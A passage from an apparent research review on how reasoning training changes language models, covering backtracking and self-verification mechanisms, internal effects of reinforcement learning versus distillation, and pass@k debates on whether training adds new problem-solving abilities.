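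Jeong and colleagues did not steer with these directions. Many directions can separate the same examples, so one that separates them well isn't necessarily the one the model uses. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) distinguished reasoning from factual recall almost perfectly in the middle layers with two different methods, but near layer 15 the two methods' directions had a similarity of only about 0.73.

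Planning is less well explained than backtracking. Resampling experiments have shown that planning sentences can have a large effect on the answer, and probes can detect when a model is decomposing a problem. But nobody has shown that strengthening a particular direction improves the model's plan in a long trace.

### Checks during a puzzle

The strongest causal evidence on checking comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* used an adapted version to test two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss 20b and gpt-oss 120b. Both solved about 95% of the problems at high reasoning effort. Their traces contained six main reasoning patterns, including spotting analogies, searching systematically, and applying the kind of strategy a person might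 use.

Within the strategic passages, the researchers corrected some of the models' faulty checks and corrupted some correct ones, which affected the accuracy of the final solution. They also used causal mediation analysis and found a small set of experts, the specialist sub-networks that these models select for each token, with strong effects on checking. Adding these experts' combined outputs to the model's activations made the model check its work.

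*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly small mechanism for checking in a model trained only on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Switching off as few as three attention heads could disable the model's checking. The model always wrote in the same format, which made the mechanism easier to find and perhaps also simpler than it would be in a general model.

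### Does reflection change the answer?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) took a much less favourable view of checking in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests and marked every point where a model produced a candidate answer. Over 90% of reflections between consecutive candidates left the answer unchanged. For most models, under 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

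More recent models behave similarly. Cheng and colleagues found that 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models typically proposed five to nine times. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that, across several model families, removing the internal signal for backtracking made models backtrack about half as often but did not change their accuracy.

These results and the Tower of Hanoi study mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kang and colleagues counted as reflection only what comes after a complete answer, so their method would not count a model correcting a wrong sign halfway through its algebra. In the Tower of Hanoi, checks can happen throughout the solution, and one bad move can ruin every move after it.

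The share of reflections that correct something is also misleading. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 85 problems out of 100, and it rechecks every answer five times. If the rechecks fix three of the 15 wrong answers, only 0.6% of the 500 reflections corrected anything, yet the number of errors fell by a fifth. Whether that is worth the extra tokens depends on how serious a mistake would be.

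The interventions also differ in what they show. Corrupting a check shows that the model acts on the result, which could be true even if its own checks seldom find an error. Halving backtracking shows that the model can do without half of it, but the remaining half may include the cases that matter. Cheng and colleagues partly tested this by making models more confident at different points in the trace. Doing so after a model had proposed an answer shortened the trace by about 1,300 tokens with little loss of accuracy. Doing so from the start lowered Olmo's score on AIME 2026 from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because it discouraged useful changes of direction early on, but that drop is only six attempts out of 120. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the drop for Olmo but made the distilled DeepSeek model's score slightly worse.

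The type of problem matters too. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking hurt distilled models on factual questions and helped them on arithmetic with altered rules. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss 120b to track which answer each model was leaning towards. On easier questions that mainly required recall, the probes could often predict the final answer long before it was evident in the text. On GPQA Diamond, the probes' predictions tracked the text much more closely, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

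Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large change in the favoured answer. They got mixed results on whether these events happened at the same moment as the change. A "wait" is therefore reasonable evidence that the model is uncertain about the question, but weaker evidence that its favoured answer is changing at that point.

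Whether backtracking helps may depend on when it happens. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 attempts at AIME problems by Qwen3-8B. They found that isolated early corrections were often compatible with a right answer, while wrong answers more often came with clusters of backtracking late in the trace. The model could be backtracking repeatedly because it can't solve the problem, rather than failing because it backtracks. Either way, an average over all backtracking can show almost no benefit even if the early corrections help, because it combines the two patterns.

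## What does reasoning training change inside the model?

The direction that makes one distilled Llama model backtrack also exists in its base model, but it doesn't cause backtracking there. This finding covers only one behaviour in one pair of models. To find out how much of a reasoning model is in place before reasoning training, researchers have also compared the preferred tokens, features, attention heads and weights of base and reasoning models. The results depend heavily on whether the training was reinforcement learning or distillation.

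### Which tokens change

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of Qwen models, each made up of a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model solved MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding, which means always taking the most likely next token. At every position, the researchers checked which token the trained model would have preferred after the same text. It preferred a different one at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, depending on the pair, and its choice was typically the base model's second or third most likely token. (Akgül and colleagues write that the choice never fell outside the base model's top five, but by their own count it did at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.)

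Most of the disagreements came where the base model was uncertain. The usual measure of this is entropy:

$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens have half each. At positions where training had changed the most likely token, the base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

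Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write and replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly in all four pairs, as the procedure guarantees. Each token added is the one the trained model would pick given the text so far, so the result is the trained model's own greedy output. That would be true even if the models disagreed on 90% of tokens, so the evidence is in how few replacements were needed, not in the matching accuracy.

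In a second test, which could have failed, the researchers used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among three or four tokens. Everywhere else they kept the base model's token, even where the trained model's differed. They intervened at only 1.2% to 8.3% of positions, yet accuracy matched the trained model's in one pair, came close in another and was well above the base model's in the other two. So the changes that matter are mostly at uncertain positions. The trained model still supplied the tokens, though, so the test doesn't explain how that model chooses the right ones.

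Shenzhi Wang and colleagues had found something similar in 2025 by changing the training itself. According to Akgül and colleagues, Wang's team restricted reinforcement learning updates to high-entropy "forking tokens", and this worked as well as updating on every token.

A few tokens can make a large difference because each one affects everything written after it. In a hypothetical 500-token solution, the model has to pick the right continuation at ten tokens, or 2% of the total. If it does so 80% of the time at each, it gets all ten right with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If training raises 80% to 95%, the probability becomes $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

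If this is most of what reinforcement learning does, a much simpler method aimed at uncertain positions should work nearly as well. To build one, Akgül and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved. They then trained a small add-on to make the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, but only at high-entropy positions. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 50.2%. Two public models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 49.6% and 43.6%. The method cost about $4, compared with estimates of $200 and $1,200 for the other two. It still learns from answers marked right or wrong and uses the same advantage formula as GRPO, so it is perhaps better described as a simplified form of reinforcement learning than as an alternative to it.

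### Which features change

Comparing features across training is awkward because a separately trained sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint gives a different dictionary each time. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this by training a single SAE per layer on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. They call the method Fixed-SAE Track. Every feature keeps the same direction throughout, so its change can be measured as

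$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$

which is feature $f$'s mean activation at the end of training minus its mean activation at the start.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, over 600 steps of GRPO. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the end of the network. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while those that shrank responded to things such as the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 steps. The SAE left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so this method would miss any change in that half.

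Du and colleagues then added the directions that had grown to the starting model's activations. They report that this recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In the scores they list, the steered model actually did slightly better than the trained one:

| Version of the model | Strict accuracy (%) | Lenient accuracy (%) | Answers in the required format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
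| Before training, with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After training | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Strict accuracy counts an answer only if it is right and in the required format, which is also what the training rewarded. Lenient accuracy ignores the format. Reinforcement learning more than tripled strict accuracy but raised lenient accuracy by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Most of the gain that steering recovered was therefore better formatting. In one problem about DVDs, the model worked out the correct answer, 7, before and after training, but only put it inside the required tags afterward.

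Longer training did improve the reasoning. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in the same test. By then 98.3% of answers were in the right format, and strict accuracy was also 40.8%. The steering result comes from the shorter run, where reasoning had improved little, so there was little improvement for steering to recover.

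Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But steering the starting model by holding the arithmetic features at a high level raised accuracy by only about 6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 34. The arithmetic features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the starting model. They seem to be necessary but far from sufficient, and something that steering doesn't reproduce keeps them active. The removal experiments gave clear results at this size but were inconclusive for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

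Worked examples in the prompt gave this model nearly all the improvement that reinforcement learning did on easy problems, but much less of it on harder ones. On GSM8K, they raised the starting model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%.

The difficulty of the training problems also affects which features grow. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that easy problems strengthened features for direct answers and basic computation and weakened those for deliberate reasoning. Problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning. Hard problems were the least reliable for training, partly because the model's rare successes may come from luck or a shortcut.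 On one geometry problem, the model wrote only the correct answer, 40, and the checker rewarded it.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Another approach is to try to turn a base model into a reasoning model without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by separating two things that training might teach: how to carry out a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and when to do it.

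They first trained very small SAEs on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The versions they selected had only 5 to 15 features, which sort sentences into broad categories. For each category, they then trained a steering vector to make the base model produce the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed.

In the resulting hybrid, both models process the same text. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the SAE identifies the category from the reasoning model's activations, the matching vector steers the base model, and the base model chooses the token. A small extra network sets the strength. The reasoning model therefore determines when to steer and towards what, but the base model does the writing. The result is a share of the gap between the two models:

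$\text{recovery} = \dfrac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported recovery of up to 91%, for QwQ-32B on MATH-500. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, the same pair recovers 14.3%. The new version covers nine pairs of models and three mathematics tests. Average recovery was about 76% for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for the other five. One of those five is QwQ-32B, whose developers trained it first on reasoning demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. The other four are distilled models, and they average about 8.5%.

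Three of the reasoning models share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so they make the cleanest comparison. These are their MATH-500 results:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

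The paper kept its title, but the evidence now supports it only for models trained purely with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues think that distillation also changes how the model carries out the steps, because the student has to imitate a teacher that may reason in ways the base model can't. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it wrote itself, so it favours methods the model already has. They accept that their steering vectors may instead be bad at capturing what distillation changes. Recovery was around zero for the two smallest distilled models and nearly 20% for the two largest. They take this to mean that larger base models already have more of the teacher's methods.

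Even for reinforcement learning, learning when to reason explains only part of the change. On competition mathematics, the hybrids for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only about 50% to 60% of the gap. The averages are much higher partly because they include GSM8K and smaller models. The hybrid also depends heavily on the reasoning model, which runs alongside it at every token and whose choices guided the training of the vectors.

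The controls show that this help isn't enough without the right vectors. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in two of the pairs, averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the category at random at each point reduced recovery to 20–28%. When random directions replaced the trained vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model.

Hybrids for the models trained with reinforcement learning also needed less steering, on about 5% to 12% of tokens, compared with 12% to 24% for the distilled models. Distilled models apparently differ from their base models more often, and in ways that are harder to reproduce.

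### New attention heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that begin to matter after training. They scored the connections inside a model as it worked on AIME 2024 problems, using a gradient-based approximation to activation patching, and kept the highest-scoring ones. They counted a head as new if it appeared in the trained model's set but not in the original model's.

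The original mathematics model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had 56 attention heads in its set. A distilled version had 32 new ones. The researchers also trained the original on one dataset of mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised training on worked solutions produced 34 new heads, and GRPO produced 19. GRPO on GSM8K problems produced 20. Heads that appeared during supervised training mostly stayed until the end. During GRPO, heads appeared and disappeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

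The count alone is weak evidence of what the heads do. Every head exists in both models, so a new one may only have moved from just below the cut-off to just above it. The researchers also used different sample text for the two kinds of model. The text for the original model began with phrases like "To determine", while the text for reasoning models began with phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the new heads may therefore respond to the style of the text.

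Tests of whether the new heads matter gave mixed results. Switching off several of them lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's scores on all four tests, for example from 66.2% to 59.0% on AMC, another mathematics contest. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching them off raised three of the four scores, including AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. The AIME gain is four problems and could be chance, but these results give little reason to think the larger model needs the new heads. The contrast between the training methods is more convincing because it agrees with the hybrid experiments.

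### Bringing back an earlier ability

Reinforcement learning can bring out behavior that did not come from pretraining. Qwen3 models can switch between a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. In non-thinking mode, the prompt includes an empty, closed thinking section, and the model goes straight to its answer. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained these models with GRPO in non-thinking mode only. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode.

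To test whether the trained model was drawing on its thinking mode, the researchers found eight dimensions at each layer that captured the difference between the two modes in the original model. While the trained model wrote, they kept resetting its activations in those dimensions to the values the original would have had for the same text. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, removing 75% of the gain over the original's 18.9%. Resetting the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most removed only 22% of the gain, and resetting random dimensions removed none. Putting the trained model's values into the original gave it half of the gain.

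A single attention head that attends to the empty thinking section accounted for 44% of the shift in Qwen3-8B's activations towards thinking mode. The researchers also scaled up the change in the model's weights without further training. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, compared with 74% in the original thinking mode. When they tripled the change, 51% of answers contained the marker that ends a thinking section, although the prompt had already closed that section.

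This is some of the best causal evidence that reinforcement learning can reactivate an ability instead of creating one. But Qwen3 had been trained for reasoning before the experiment began. The ability came from that training as well as from pretraining, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

### How small a change to the weights is enough?

One can also ask how much of a model has to change. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

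$W' = W + AB$

At rank 1, $A$ is a single column and $B$ is a single row. For each token, the adapter computes one number, which measures how far the input points along one direction, and adds a second direction, scaled by that number, to the output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 8,192 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-1 adapters for the matrices of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the full model, but recovered most of the gain from training all the parameters: 73% on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH-500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond. On AIME, the original model solved 7 of 30 problems, the version with adapters solved 15, and the fully trained version solved 18.

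The adapters produce 448 numbers per token, some of which respond to recognisable things, such as the word "wait". Steering the model along their directions was inconclusive. The effect was noticeable only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and at that strength the model became very prone to backtracking. Removing the adapters from the feed-forward blocks did much more damage than removing those from attention, so counting new attention heads probably misses a large part of what distillation changes.

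Reinforcement learning can work with far fewer parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built an adapter from fixed random matrices that recombine the model's own main directions, and trained only the weights given to those matrices. With 13 trained numbers, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with as many numbers reached 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO. The untrained model scores 88.2% in another of their comparisons, so part of the 15-point gain may be due to formatting or the prompt. But training 13 numbers also raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

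Thirteen numbers at this precision take up 26 bytes. That is too little to store methods for solving mathematics problems, and the random matrices contain no mathematical knowledge, so almost all of the ability must come from the original model. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs so few numbers because a right-or-wrong mark gives at most one bit of information per answer. Supervised training also makes the model learn the wording and other incidental details of each example. This would help explain why distillation changes more inside the model, even when the scores are similar.

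How small the change can be also depends on the starting model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, split each of the original model's matrices into pairs of input and output directions:

$W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$

The matrix multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the strength $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. Zhang and colleagues kept only a compact part of the change made by reinforcement learning, which reconnects the strongest of these existing directions so that input along $v_j$ can also add to the output along $u_i$. For two models that had already had reasoning training, they needed only 1% of the directions. In the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the part they kept was equivalent to about 0.58% of the model's parameters, and the AIME 2024 score was 40.2%,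 compared with 40.3% with the full change.

A model trained directly from a raw base model needed 30% of the directions. The claim that the method preserves over 99% of performance also makes the result look somewhat better than it is. On AIME 2024, the edited version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.9%, compared with 79.6% for the unedited version. But the model had already scored 74.5% before reinforcement learning, so the edited version kept about 87% of the gain.

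*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) analyzes the change that reasoning training makes inside the model and reports one dominant direction followed by a long, regular series of weaker ones. The researchers interpret the dominant direction as a switch that activates reasoning and the weaker ones as refinements.

These comparisons make it likely that short reinforcement learning runs mostly change when and how reliably a model uses abilities it already has. Reinforcement learning may still add something more, since the longer run by Du and colleagues did improve the reasoning, and the hybrids left much of the gap on harder mathematics unexplained. The hybrid results suggest that distillation changes the reasoning steps themselves, although rank-1 adapters can produce most of the gain.

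The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it adds something new. Suppose one part of a model can work out an intermediate result that a later part could use, but nothing connects the two. A rank-1 change could connect them, and the model could then do a calculation that neither part could do alone, even though almost all of the machinery was already there.

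## Can a trained model solve problems its base model could not?

Researchers test whether training adds an ability by comparing which problems a base model and its trained version can solve. A higher pass@1 may only mean that the trained model solves the same problems more reliably, so researchers usually give the base model hundreds of attempts and see whether it catches up.

### Where the curves cross

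In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each base model with an RLVR-trained version on six mathematics benchmarks, mostly drawing 128 samples per problem, or 1,024 on harder tests such as AIME 2024. The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same for coding and visual mathematics.

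They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

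Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions its base model could already reach, but causes it to lose some of the rarer ones. They also found that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model along the whole pass@k curve, which fits the internal evidence that distillation changes a model more than reinforcement learning does.

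### Lucky answers

A large $k$ gives bad reasoning many chances to reach a right answer by luck. Someone guessing at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers has a 0.1% chance per attempt. Over 1,024 attempts this becomes

$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1024} \approx 64\%$

Random guessing would get about 19 of the 30 problems right, as many as the trained model did. Models don't guess uniformly, so their guesses could be right more or less often than this. But RLVR tends to make a model's answers less varied, so the trained model makes fewer distinct guesses in the same number of attempts. The comparison at large $k$ may therefore favour the base model.

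Lucky guesses can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 (leaving out an ambiguous case) and 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

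Right answers reached through flawed reasoning may explain a good part of base models' high pass@K scores on AIME. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct and complete. It otherwise uses the usual pass@K formula. If 12 of 1,024 answers are right but only one has sound reasoning, then at $K = 256$ ordinary pass@K is 97% and CoT-Pass@K is 25%.

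Wen and colleagues applied the stricter measure to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. Under ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up as usual. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap on AIME 2025 is more informative because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC, and there was none on Minerva. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 extends the claim to coding.

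Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning because there were too many solutions to read by hand. The researchers had it check each solution several times and confirmed some of the hardest cases themselves. But a judge's mistakes add up over many solutions, just as lucky answers do. If it wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, it has a 39% chance of accepting at least one out of 50. The judge had also learned from a reasoning model's traces, so it may prefer solutions that spell out every step, as trained models' solutions tend to do. The result is good evidence that the trained model writes sound solutions to more AIME problems than its base model, but some of the gap could come from clearer explanations.

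Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's traces are sound, and sound traces give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. GRPO then gives sound traces an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36. But a flawed trace that ends in the right answer still gets the full reward. When the researchers repeated the training, a substantial share of the correct answers to easy training questions still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

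### Gains hidden by losses

A drop in pass@256 is the net result of problems lost and problems gained. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that its base model could, but it solved 5.4% that the base model couldn't. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore separates keeping rare solutions, discovering new ones, and making dependable ones more frequent, which is what ordinary RLVR is mainly good at.

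Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked these gains and losses while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number as training continued. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

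Their explanation is that most training effort goes to problems the model can already solve some of the time. If one of eight samples is correct, the success rate is probably near 1 in 8, so pass@256 is practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives. When they trained only on problems where all eight samples had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

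Some of the apparent gains and losses in any such count will be noise, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. The performance of Chen and colleagues' improved training method is also mixed evidence for new abilities. The method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 16 problems to 19, but on three other benchmarks it matched the base model to within half a point. It discourages wrong answers the model has already given, which probably makes the model try a wider range of numbers. On AIME, that alone could produce a few more correct guesses.

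### Problems the base model never solved

Short training on familiar mathematics may be too limited to produce new abilities. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 paper *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also reported some loss in pass@k. Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped too soon. Training for longer is clearly not enough by itself, since longer training on a single set of mathematics problems lowered pass@256 in both experiments above.

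Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built an artificial task in which they could check every step. The model learned rules for replacing a string of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long word to one letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time to the harder words would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly.

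On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps only after about 12,500, so a shorter run would have missed most of the effect. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers worked faster at first, but progress then levelled off, and many of the resulting shortcuts were invalid. GRPO also trains on wrong answers, so it discourages bad shortcuts that appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

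The base model already had all the rules but lacked a way to compress them. The researchers found something similar in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO training, the model could find solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

A study of mazes reports an even sharper contrast. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, trained a Qwen model that reads images to find its way through mazes of up to five steps, then tested it on longer ones. Shen and colleagues presented the work at the ACL conference in 2026. These are the percentages of mazes solved:

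| Steps | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3 | 74.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 17.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 41.0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shen and colleagues take the zeros as proof that the base model could not produce the correct paths. But there are only $4^5 = 1{,}024$ sequences of five moves in four directions, so someone who knew the length and guessed at random would have a 63% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. A model that never finds it does worse than random guessing, perhaps because its answers tend to have the wrong length. On one-step mazes, the base model scored 26.3%, about the same as picking a direction at random.

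The single-attempt scores are better evidence. The trained model scored 7.6% on five-step mazes, nearly 80 times the guesser's rate. It scored 0.5% on six-step mazes, which it had never trained on, about 20 times the guesser's rate. The model did learn something about mazes that was barely evident in the base model.

### Combining separate skills

The grammar experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has into new methods. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using made-up functions that transform strings. They first taught a model the individual functions by next-token training, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried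 over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

Yuan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that models trained on separate mathematical skills mostly failed at problems that required combining two of them.

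*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the positive result. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems helped only if the model had first seen some worked two-part examples, even though the model could do each part separately without them.

Chain length may account for the difference. A model that knows two functions will occasionally combine them correctly by chance, and training can then reinforce the success. With four or five functions, it may never succeed. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found this in three small language models. Some versions could carry out every function reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined problems, reinforcement learning produced large gains in these versions.

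### When every answer fails

Under GRPO, a problem whose sampled answers all fail adds nothing to the update, because every advantage is zero. For a problem with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and 16 samples, the chance of getting any signal is

$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{16} \approx 0.16\%$

or about one group in 625. Chen and colleagues drew eight samples per problem in each of 20 passes. At that success rate, a problem would have had a 1.6% chance of producing even one correct answer in the whole run. When a correct answer does turn up among 16, its advantage is about +3.9, so the hard part is finding it.

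The limit applies to a single problem, though. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on easier ones can raise its success rate on a problem that has never given a training signal. The two hardest levels of the grammar task and the six-step mazes weren't in the training data.

A curriculum deliberately uses this by mixing in problems the model sometimes solves and moving on to harder ones as it improves. Teaching the component skills first has a similar purpose, since it makes accidental success more likely.

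Partial credit also helps by reducing the number of attempts needed to find a solution. In the maze study, an incomplete answer earned a reward for each correct move before the first mistake. Finding five moves by trial and error can take about a thousand attempts if only the complete path counts, but at most 20 if each move is graded separately. This reward also reveals much more about the solution than a right-or-wrong grade does, so the maze result is better evidence about reinforcement learning with good feedback than about ordinary RLVR.

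Chen and colleagues instead dropped the comparison between answers in a group and gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, so the model learned what to avoid even when all eight answers were wrong.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 samples per problem to find the edge of a model's ability. They then trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that edge and applied GRPO. They repeated this curriculum three times. Across five models, it raised pass@256 on three mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 points over the base model, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Some of this gain comes from distillation, which everyone in the dispute agrees can add abilities. But the stronger model supplied solutions to only about 60 problems per model, so reinforcement learning probably played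 a large part in extending what the models learned from them to other problems.

### What "new" can mean

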